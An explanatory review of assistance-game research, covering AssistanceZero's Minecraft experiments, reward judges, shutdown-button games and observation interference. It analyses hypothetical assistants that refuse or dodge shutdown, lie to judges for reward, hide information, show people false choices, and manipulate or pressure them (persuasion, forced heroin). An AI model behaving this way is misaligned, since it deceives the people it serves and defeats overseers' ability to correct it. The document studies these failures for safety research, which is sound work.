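For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made an exact method exponentially faster by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. It also relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally. But the games still had fewer than 20 possible goals until Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400.

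Their game takes place in a version of the video game Minecraft. Two players build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which holds air or one of nine other kinds of block. Only the human can see the goal θ, which is a complete plan of the house. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. The houses come from an existing dataset, and the researchers kept some for testing.

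The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant could build a house when it knew the plan, but it barely helped when it didn't. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly. The researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting so that it could place the blocks instead.

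Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search requires the result and reward of each move, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero's network therefore also predicts the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house, and the human's next action. The search uses these predictions to compare plans.

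Training the assistant also requires a model of a human for it to work with. The researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 episodes, with an experienced player acting as the assistant in half of the episodes, and compared eight human models. Models that maximized reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with search predicted actions nearly as well and built at about the speed of a real person.

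| Simulated human | Assistant | Human's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| imitation | none | 200 | – |
| imitation | best version of PPO | 191 | 7.2% |
| imitation | AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% |
| imitation with search | none | 245 | – |
| imitation with search | supervised fine-tuning | 241 | 2.9% |
| imitation with search | AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

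With the first human model, AssistanceZero also increased the share of the house that the pair completed from 70.8% to 79.8%. The assistant in the fifth row first learned to predict builders' actions without seeing the plan, and then to imitate the experienced player. This corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of language model training that normally comes before RLHF.

The researchers then tested the assistants with people. Each participant built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. In the other four, which came in random order, they worked alone, with AssistanceZero, with the fine-tuned assistant and with a human expert. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 and the expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were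 also impressed by how it responded to corrections, because when they removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others.

### What the Minecraft experiments leave untested

The results are good evidence that assistance games can produce helpful assistants in a fairly complex setting. But they don't test the claim about deception, because the researchers did not train an assistant with RLHF for comparison or measure whether any assistant deceived people.

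Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF is hard to apply in this game. It usually assumes a single agent, and for language models, it compares alternatives for one message at a time. Here, people would have to judge single moves by the assistant, more than half of which just change its position. Few people could say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. They also point out that supervised fine-tuning alone often brings language models close to the performance of RLHF. This may justify using supervised fine-tuning instead of RLHF to compare helpfulness, but a model that imitates an expert has no incentive to fool raters, so the comparison can't show whether assistance games remove that incentive.

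The game also gives an assistant little opportunity to deceive. The assistant can only move, place blocks and break blocks, so it can't send messages or claim to have finished something. The participants in the recorded sessions saw the plan as a transparent blueprint over the building site, so they could compare each block with it. An assistant trained with RLHF might have behaved honestly here too.

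The human models are also limited because they were trained on data from people building alone or with a helpful expert, so they presumably contain very little information about how people react to being misled. In the tower example, the assistant avoids persuasion because it knows how persuasion changes the answer. An assistant that practised only with these models would have no good way to learn this.

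### Replacing the true goal with a judge

During training, AssistanceZero has something that no designer has for a real user, which is the correct answer. The simulator chooses the house, so it can calculate the true reward and use the plan itself to train the network's predictions. One term of the training loss is

−log p(θ | h),

which is small when the network gave the true plan a high probability. Another term trains the network to estimate the true total reward.

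This makes it harder for the assistant to exploit mistakes in its estimate of the goal. If the search leads it into situations where the estimate is too confident, it earns less reward than expected, and those episodes help correct the estimate. The two parts learn together, much as Shah recommends. After training, the assistant can work with real people without seeing their plans, but it has learned to interpret their behaviour from games in which the simulator had access to the goal.

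Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task a person might want done. One language model would see the description and play the person. At the end, a second model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They argue that this would give the assistant less incentive to deceive, because even if it fooled the simulated person, the judge would still give it a low reward. This is weaker than their general claim that assistance games remove the incentive.

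The judge can't measure the quality of the work as directly as the simulator can measure a block's position. Let J(h, θ) be the judge's score for a conversation h. The assistant still can't change θ, because the task was chosen before the conversation began. The learning process therefore remains uninfluenceable, with J(·, θ) replacing the true reward function R_θ. But the assistant writes much of h, and it may be able to make unfinished work look finished. This would raise J without raising R_θ, putting the assistant in the same position as the agent whose fixed reward function counts its teacher's smiles.

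Whether the assistant gains by lying depends on the scoring rule as well as on the judge's ability. Suppose the judge gives 1 point if it accepts a claim of success and 0 otherwise, and the assistant knows that it has failed. The assistant gets nothing if it admits the failure. If it claims success and the judge believes it with probability q, it expects q points, so it gains by lying unless the judge catches every such lie. If the judge instead deducted 1 point for a rejected claim, the lie would be worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average, which is negative if the judge catches more than half of such lies.

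*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tests language models with a similar arrangement of user, assistant and judge. In one part, the assistant can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find out which animal, fruit, landmark, sport or kind of weather the user has in mind, and the judge checks its guess after every turn. The judge only has to compare the guess with a known answer, so the assistant could say little to mislead it. The study tests existing models without training them, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from trying to satisfy the judge.

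A judge that is given the correct answer may still reward wrong ones during training. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model on factual questions, with GPT-4o as the judge and the correct answer supplied for each question. The researchers warn that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers, which leads to reward hacking. This is a remark about their training setup and not a controlled experiment, but checking a factual answer is much simpler than deciding whether a long conversation gave someone what they wanted.

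For programming, Laidlaw and colleagues propose using tests the simulated person can't see. The assistant would then have reason to look for bugs the person hadn't noticed. A persuasive explanation has no effect on a test, so this version is closer to the Minecraft game. But it still rewards only what the tests cover, and designers can't write complete tests for most of what people ask an assistant to do.

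A language model simulating the person also has to react realistically to deception. If it is harder to fool than real people are, the assistant will misjudge how much it can rely on what people tell it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest further training on real conversations, which would help to the extent that those conversations include people being misled.

### Work since AssistanceZero

Some later work on assistants avoids inferring a reward function. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, argue that training on an inferred reward often encourages an assistant to finish tasks by itself when it should leave important decisions to the person. They instead train language models to increase a person's empowerment, which is their ability to bring about the changes they want. In a study, 18 people preferred the resulting assistant to a strong alternative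 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions than the alternative, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. Because the method learns from existing text and doesn't need human ratings, it avoids the incentive to please raters during training. The argument from assistance games, that deception would spoil the assistant's evidence about a hidden true reward, doesn't apply here because this assistant doesn't maximize such a reward.

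Other researchers have worked on the theory while keeping the human's goal hidden from the assistant. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues presented what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. In each round, the human sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The researchers measure success by "assistance regret", the difference between what the two players earn over all rounds and what they would have earned with the best pair of policies in hindsight. This measures how well the players learn to work together, without assuming that they agreed on a plan beforehand.

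The human's preferences can change from one round to the next, so the theory no longer needs a single permanent goal. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round, so nothing the assistant does can affect what the human will want later. They also prove fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally in the adaptive setting, where this restriction doesn't hold.

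## When an assistance-game agent still influences the human

The proof that an assistant can't rig the goal it learns relies on the assistant's own prior and model of the human. It also requires the goal to be settled before the assistant acts and to stay the same afterwards, in a world that both the assistant and the human can see. If one of these assumptions fails, the assistant may mislead people even without any incentive to rig what it learns. Even if they all hold, it may pressure people in order to learn what they want.

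### A false belief about the parents

A learning process is uninfluenceable only relative to the agent's prior, so the definition offers little protection if the prior is false. In the career grid experiments, Armstrong and colleagues trained each agent in worlds that matched its beliefs. Suppose instead that the agent is sure its parents agree, but its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". As in the original experiments, the mother's answer is correct.

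The agent believes that either answer will settle the question, so it asks its father, who is closer. He says "doctor". The agent walks back and takes the stethoscope, making three moves in all, and believes it has earned 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The stethoscope is worth nothing under the banker's reward function, so the agent's true reward is −0.3. It could have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money.

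The agent did not try to steer the answer. It expected ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent it asked, and it chose the father only to save two moves. Yet its choice of parent determined its career, as it does for a child rigging the process. Counterfactual reward learning would not have helped. An agent with the same false belief that had to follow its mother's advice would also ask the father, because it would take his answer as proof of hers. If it later heard the mother say "banker", it couldn't use Bayes's rule to update its beliefs, because its prior gives that history a probability of zero.

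The human model in an assistance game can be wrong in the same way. Suppose, in the example of the tower and the wall, that everyone says "tower" after a strong push, but the assistant's model leaves out this effect. If the assistant pushes, it hears "tower", gives the tower a probability of 0.9 and expects 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points, but it earns only 2 on average.

An assistant that plans with this model has no reason to push, since it doesn't expect a push to change anything. The danger arises if the assistant is instead trained by trial and error to take actions that lead to high *estimated* reward, while the rule for interpreting answers stays fixed. The estimate averages 2.25 without a push and 3.6 with one, so the assistant would learn to push, even though this lowers the true reward.

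In the discussion of *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Shah agreed that a system built like this would rig its own learning. He would instead find the best policy for the whole game, including its mistaken model of the human, and then use that policy in the real world. Such an assistant would try to learn what people want, get it wrong and act on the mistake, but it would not deliberately bias its learning. Armstrong replied that the assistant's actions wouldn't count as rigging from its own perspective, even if they would from people's. Shah's distinction helps predict what an assistant will do, but the person may be equally badly off in either case.

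### Refusing an order to shut down

People could limit the harm from a mistaken model by switching the assistant off, if it lets them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in 2017 that an assistant unsure about its goal has a reason to obey a shutdown order, because the order is evidence that carrying on would be bad. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can remove this reason.

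In his basic game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The assistant can choose a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, or a safe option worth 1. The human recommends one and the assistant decides. In 10% of games, the programmers have got a sign wrong, and the assistant believes that the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. It then takes the risky option whatever the human recommends. The recommendation may still reveal θ, but the assistant believes that the risky option is better for either value.

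The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, and losing 50 points in each of those games contributes −2.5 to the average score. The score in every other game is at most 2, so the average is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, however good the human's advice is. Carey then adds a shutdown button, which works only after the assistant has set out towards the risky option.

| Version of the game | What the faulty assistant does when told to stop | Best average result for the human |
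|---|---|---|
| the assistant decides whether to obey | carries on | negative |
| its program forces it to obey | stops | 0.9 |
| forced to obey, but can avoid the button | avoids the button | negative |
| gets a large reward for stopping | stops, but a sound assistant stops too | 0 |
| stopping pays as much as carrying on; avoiding the button costs a little | stops | positive |
| stopping pays as much as carrying on; avoiding the button gains a little | avoids the button | negative |

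In the second version, the human always recommends the safe option and orders a shutdown if the assistant doesn't take it. A sound assistant then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0. The last two versions use a simple form of Armstrong's utility indifference, and a tiny change in payoffs determines whether it works. Such a change might arise if the assistant finds that it can use the button's parts for something else.

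All of this is consistent with the theorems about obedient assistants. One of them, by Milli and colleagues, shows that an assistant does no harm on average by departing from the human's recommendations, but only if its beliefs about θ are correct. Carey objects that designers want a shutdown button for when they have made a mistake.

Milli and colleagues had also proposed a check for bad models. The assistant obeys for a fixed number of steps, tests how well its model predicts the human's orders, and keeps obeying permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey describes an assistant whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. This assistant predicts the orders perfectly, passes the test and then always takes the bad action. He would prefer a small shutdown program that people can verify separately, combined with an assistant that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks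 it is quite feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make a certain kind of agent meet all five requirements for accepting correction that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The agent maximizes the discounted sum of its reward and has two special actions. One shuts it down, with a reward of 0 from then on. The other permanently replaces its reward with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. The paper proposes separate, ranked rewards, so that the agent considers its task only after the safety rewards have ruled out certain actions.

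This doesn't automatically apply to assistance games. An agent gains from replacing the reward only if it counts the replacement as its own, and an assistant scored by a fixed hidden goal would gain nothing. But the proposal has the same purpose as Carey's separate shutdown program, which is to keep the agent's response to correction from depending on whether it has understood its task.

### Deciding which fact to learn

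Even without programming errors, an assistant needs a rule that connects what people do to what they want. Armstrong calls this a bridging law. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, he gives the example of someone who orders Sichuan hot pot, praises it, recommends it to friends and goes back for more. This is normally good evidence that they like hot pot. But if the restaurant belongs to a mobster they owe money to, and he sometimes cooks the dish himself, it is very weak evidence of that. A prior over preferences doesn't contain this kind of knowledge, so Armstrong thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in the bridging law.

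Suppose designers take a shortcut and let the programmer's answer decide between cake and death. Although the agent appears to be learning a fact, the programmer hasn't answered yet, so the agent can trick, bribe or force them into naming whichever is easier to deliver. To fix this, designers would have to treat the answer as evidence about something already settled. They would then still need the bridging law to specify how strongly an answer counts as evidence after a trick, a bribe or a threat.

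The post is a reply to Shah and Charlie Steiner. Armstrong accepts Shah's claim that an optimal policy won't rig the learning, as long as the agent can't influence the hidden fact. But he argues that the agent may still do terrible things if the bridging law is wrong. His example is the usual assumption that people know their own reward function and act on it, apart from random errors.

Suppose the assistant works out that people will usually refuse heroin if asked beforehand, but will usually ask for more once they have had some. Under the assumed law, both responses reflect a goal that the person knows, so the assistant needs a reward function that explains both. One candidate is

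R = I_asked · R_no heroin + I_forced · R_heroin,

where I_asked is 1 if someone asks the person first, and I_forced is 1 if the person has to take the drug before anyone asks. Once this seems plausible enough, the best plan may be to give people heroin without asking. The assistant hasn't biased its learning, because it has only predicted how people behave and interpreted this by the rule it received.

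Armstrong adds that Bayesian reasoning makes the mistake harder to avoid. A cruder system could ignore anything people say after being forced to take a drug. A Bayesian assistant has to explain what they would say as soon as it can predict it, even if it never gives anyone the drug.

Steiner defended assistance games on the grounds that the people in them are trying to help the assistant understand, not just being observed, so they can tell it not to give them heroin. Armstrong agreed that this makes assistance games slightly safer than learning by watching. But a capable enough assistant could predict every such warning, and the bridging law alone would then determine what the warnings meant.

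Armstrong later noted that he had misunderstood Shah, whose claim was narrower. In the comments, Shah agreed that assuming people are rational would probably be unsafe. But he pointed out that the heroin case involves a strange reward function, not a rigged learning process, so the two agree on the mathematics.

### Preferences that change

Shah's argument requires the person's goal to stay the same throughout an episode. He acknowledged that a real person might first reject heroin and later want it, and that a policy designed for a fixed goal would then no longer be the best. Armstrong replied that the requirement of a fixed goal is less clear than it seems. For example, people want food when they are hungry but not when they are full. A designer could describe this as two alternating goals or as one permanent goal of not being hungry, and an assistant would behave identically under both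 descriptions.

A standard decision process scores every event with one reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models a "dynamic reward" version, in which the person's reward function R_θ can change over time and the AI's actions can influence the change. Different versions of the person may then score the same event differently, so a designer has to decide which version's scores count.

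Suppose someone wants a wall, which is worth 1 to them. The assistant can talk them into wanting a tower, which would then be worth 4 to them.

| Preference that counts | Build the wall | Persuade, then build a tower |
|---|---|---|
| the original one | 1 | 0 |
| the later one | 1 | 4 |

If the later preference counts, the assistant gains 3 by changing the person's mind, just as the child gains by picking the parent with the more rewarding answer. Counting the original preference instead removes that gain, but the assistant will then build the wall even for someone who has changed their mind for good reasons of their own. Counterfactual agents have the same fault when they disregard a real correction. The paper argues more generally that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence when preferences can change.

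Neither row of the table can be right in every case. Armstrong imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would love them after a few tries. Most people would let an assistant argue for trying strawberries but not force heroin on anyone, and they wouldn't want the assistant to prevent their tastes from ever changing. Armstrong suggests that, for a very powerful AI, arguing and forcing may be almost the same, so designers would have to write their own judgement about the difference into the bridging law. Shah agreed that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing" this challenge.

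The repeated games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied don't resolve it either, because they exclude the preference changes that an assistant could cause.

### Hiding information for the person's benefit

Early work on assistance games assumed that both players could see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, including Russell, drop this assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2025) and ask whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever interfere with what the human sees.

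Their first example supports the case for assistance games. An assistant installs software on a machine with logging off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it. If the assistant switches logging on first, the person runs the experiment only when the installation succeeds, which gives an average value of 0.5 over successes and failures. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures, whereas RLHF rewarded hiding them in Lang and colleagues' software example.

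The next example goes the other way. It involves ten versions of CUDA, software for computing on graphics chips:

1. The person requests a list of the available versions. Only some of these work with their other software, and they don't know which.
2. The assistant knows which versions are compatible but can't send a message. All it can do is remove versions from the list.
3. The person sees what is left of the list and installs one version from it.
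4. Both players earn 1 if that version is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

The best assistant removes every incompatible version, so any version the person installs from the remaining ones will work. If the full list had four versions and only one worked, the person would have had a one-in-four chance of success. The game has only one possible goal, so the incentive to hide versions does not come from uncertainty about what the person wants.

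Emmons and colleagues call an action interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but give the human a strictly more informative view. Removing versions from the list meets this definition. But a person who knows the assistant's *policy* learns more from the short list than from the full one, because every version on the short list works. Emmons and colleagues prove that if we apply the definition to whole policies instead of single actions, the players can always do as well as possible without interference.

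For this reason, they avoid the word "deception". A person who knows how the assistant behaves can form accurate probabilities about the world even when it hides things. Real users often won't know how it behaves. A user who took the short list at face value would still install a working version, but might also conclude that the missing versions didn't exist.

If the human also plays optimally, hiding is unnecessary when the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, or when it can send the human as much information as it likes. In both cases, Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions, though they don't prove this for every optimal pair. They also warn that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them, so they expect the problem to remain relevant for assistants that can talk.

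The assistant has another reason to interfere when the person makes mistakes. In the standard model of a noisily rational human, the person chooses an option with value v with probability proportional to exp(βv), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. For example, such a person might have to choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. After reading the summary, the person compares an average value of 4 with 0.

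With β = 1, the choices turn out as follows:

| What the person reads | Values they compare | Chance of a mistake | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| full manual | 7 and 0, or 1 and 0 | 0.1% or 27% | 3.86 |
| short summary | 4 and 0 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The manual leads to many low-stakes mistakes, which together lose more reward than the summary's few mistakes. An assistant that maximizes reward therefore withholds the manual. Neither player has private information in this game, so better communication can't remove the incentive. The incentive depends on the person's error rate, and in this example the manual is better if β is below about 0.77.

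The result comes entirely from the assumption that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value, not from the length of the manual. The assistant therefore has good reason to withhold information only to the extent that its model of the human is accurate.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game with five products. The value of each product is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person can see the first number for every product, and the assistant can see the second for some of them. The assistant can hide products before the person makes a noisy choice. When the assistant could see none of the second numbers, each additional hidden product lowered the average reward. As it saw more of them, hiding more products became worthwhile. With a person who chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect making the choice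 itself. The simulation used 30,000 trials per setting but no real people, so it shows how the trade-off works in one model but not how often it would arise in practice.

### Testing and pressing the person

An assistant may also interfere to learn. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a person chooses between two computers in a cluster. The person cares a lot about whether a computer is designed for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Later, the assistant will have to choose between the two designs on the person's behalf. Suppose both computers now on offer are designed for ordinary processors. If the assistant displays them accurately, the person picks their favourite brand, and the assistant learns nothing about which design they prefer.

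If the assistant instead makes one of them look like a graphics computer, the person's choice reveals this preference. The later choice is worth 10 if the assistant gets it right, and the present one is worth at most 1. An assistant that started with even odds would therefore raise the expected value of the later choice from 5 to 10 and lose at most 1 on the present one, so its best response to this person is to show them a false choice.

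This depends on the person being short-sighted, meaning that they pick whatever looks best when their choice has no further effect on the world. A person who played optimally could use the choice as a code, for example by taking the first computer to indicate a preference for graphics chips, but both players would have to understand the code. Emmons and colleagues prove that the incentive disappears if the two can exchange messages freely, because the person can then state the preference. They add that asking before every decision would be a burden if the assistant had many decisions to make.

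Laidlaw and colleagues expect an uncertain assistant to ask clarifying questions. The computer example shows that the same uncertainty can also give the assistant a reason to trick the human. Asking and tricking both reduce its uncertainty, and an optimal assistant chooses whichever brings the higher total reward.

An assistant might also interrogate the person forcefully, which Everitt and colleagues' Claim 4 does not rule out. In the tower example, an ordinary answer gives the assistant an expected reward of 2.25. If it could press the person until it was certain, its expected reward would be ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5. The gain of 0.25 is small for one job, but if the same answer determined 100 identical jobs, the gain would be 25, and the assistant would be willing to cause up to 25 points' worth of distress to get the answer.

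A defender can reply that the assistant and the person share this reward function, so if it includes the person's distress, the assistant will press them only when they benefit overall. The reply is sound if the assistant already knows how much people dislike being pressed. If it still has to learn this, it may distress them before it finds out how much they mind.

A reader of Armstrong's post on updating priors raised a similar difficulty. An AI's actions may harm a person so badly that their behaviour no longer reflects what they value, even if they had been perfectly rational before. The AI would therefore need limits on its actions before it knew the person's goal. The reader noted that researchers in safe reinforcement learning study such limits for much simpler tasks, like moving a robotic arm without breaking anything.

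Shah gives an example of this in which an assistant has a mistaken model of the human. The assistant doesn't try to rig anything, but it might give someone heroin to check whether they like it, conclude from their reaction that they love it, and give them more.
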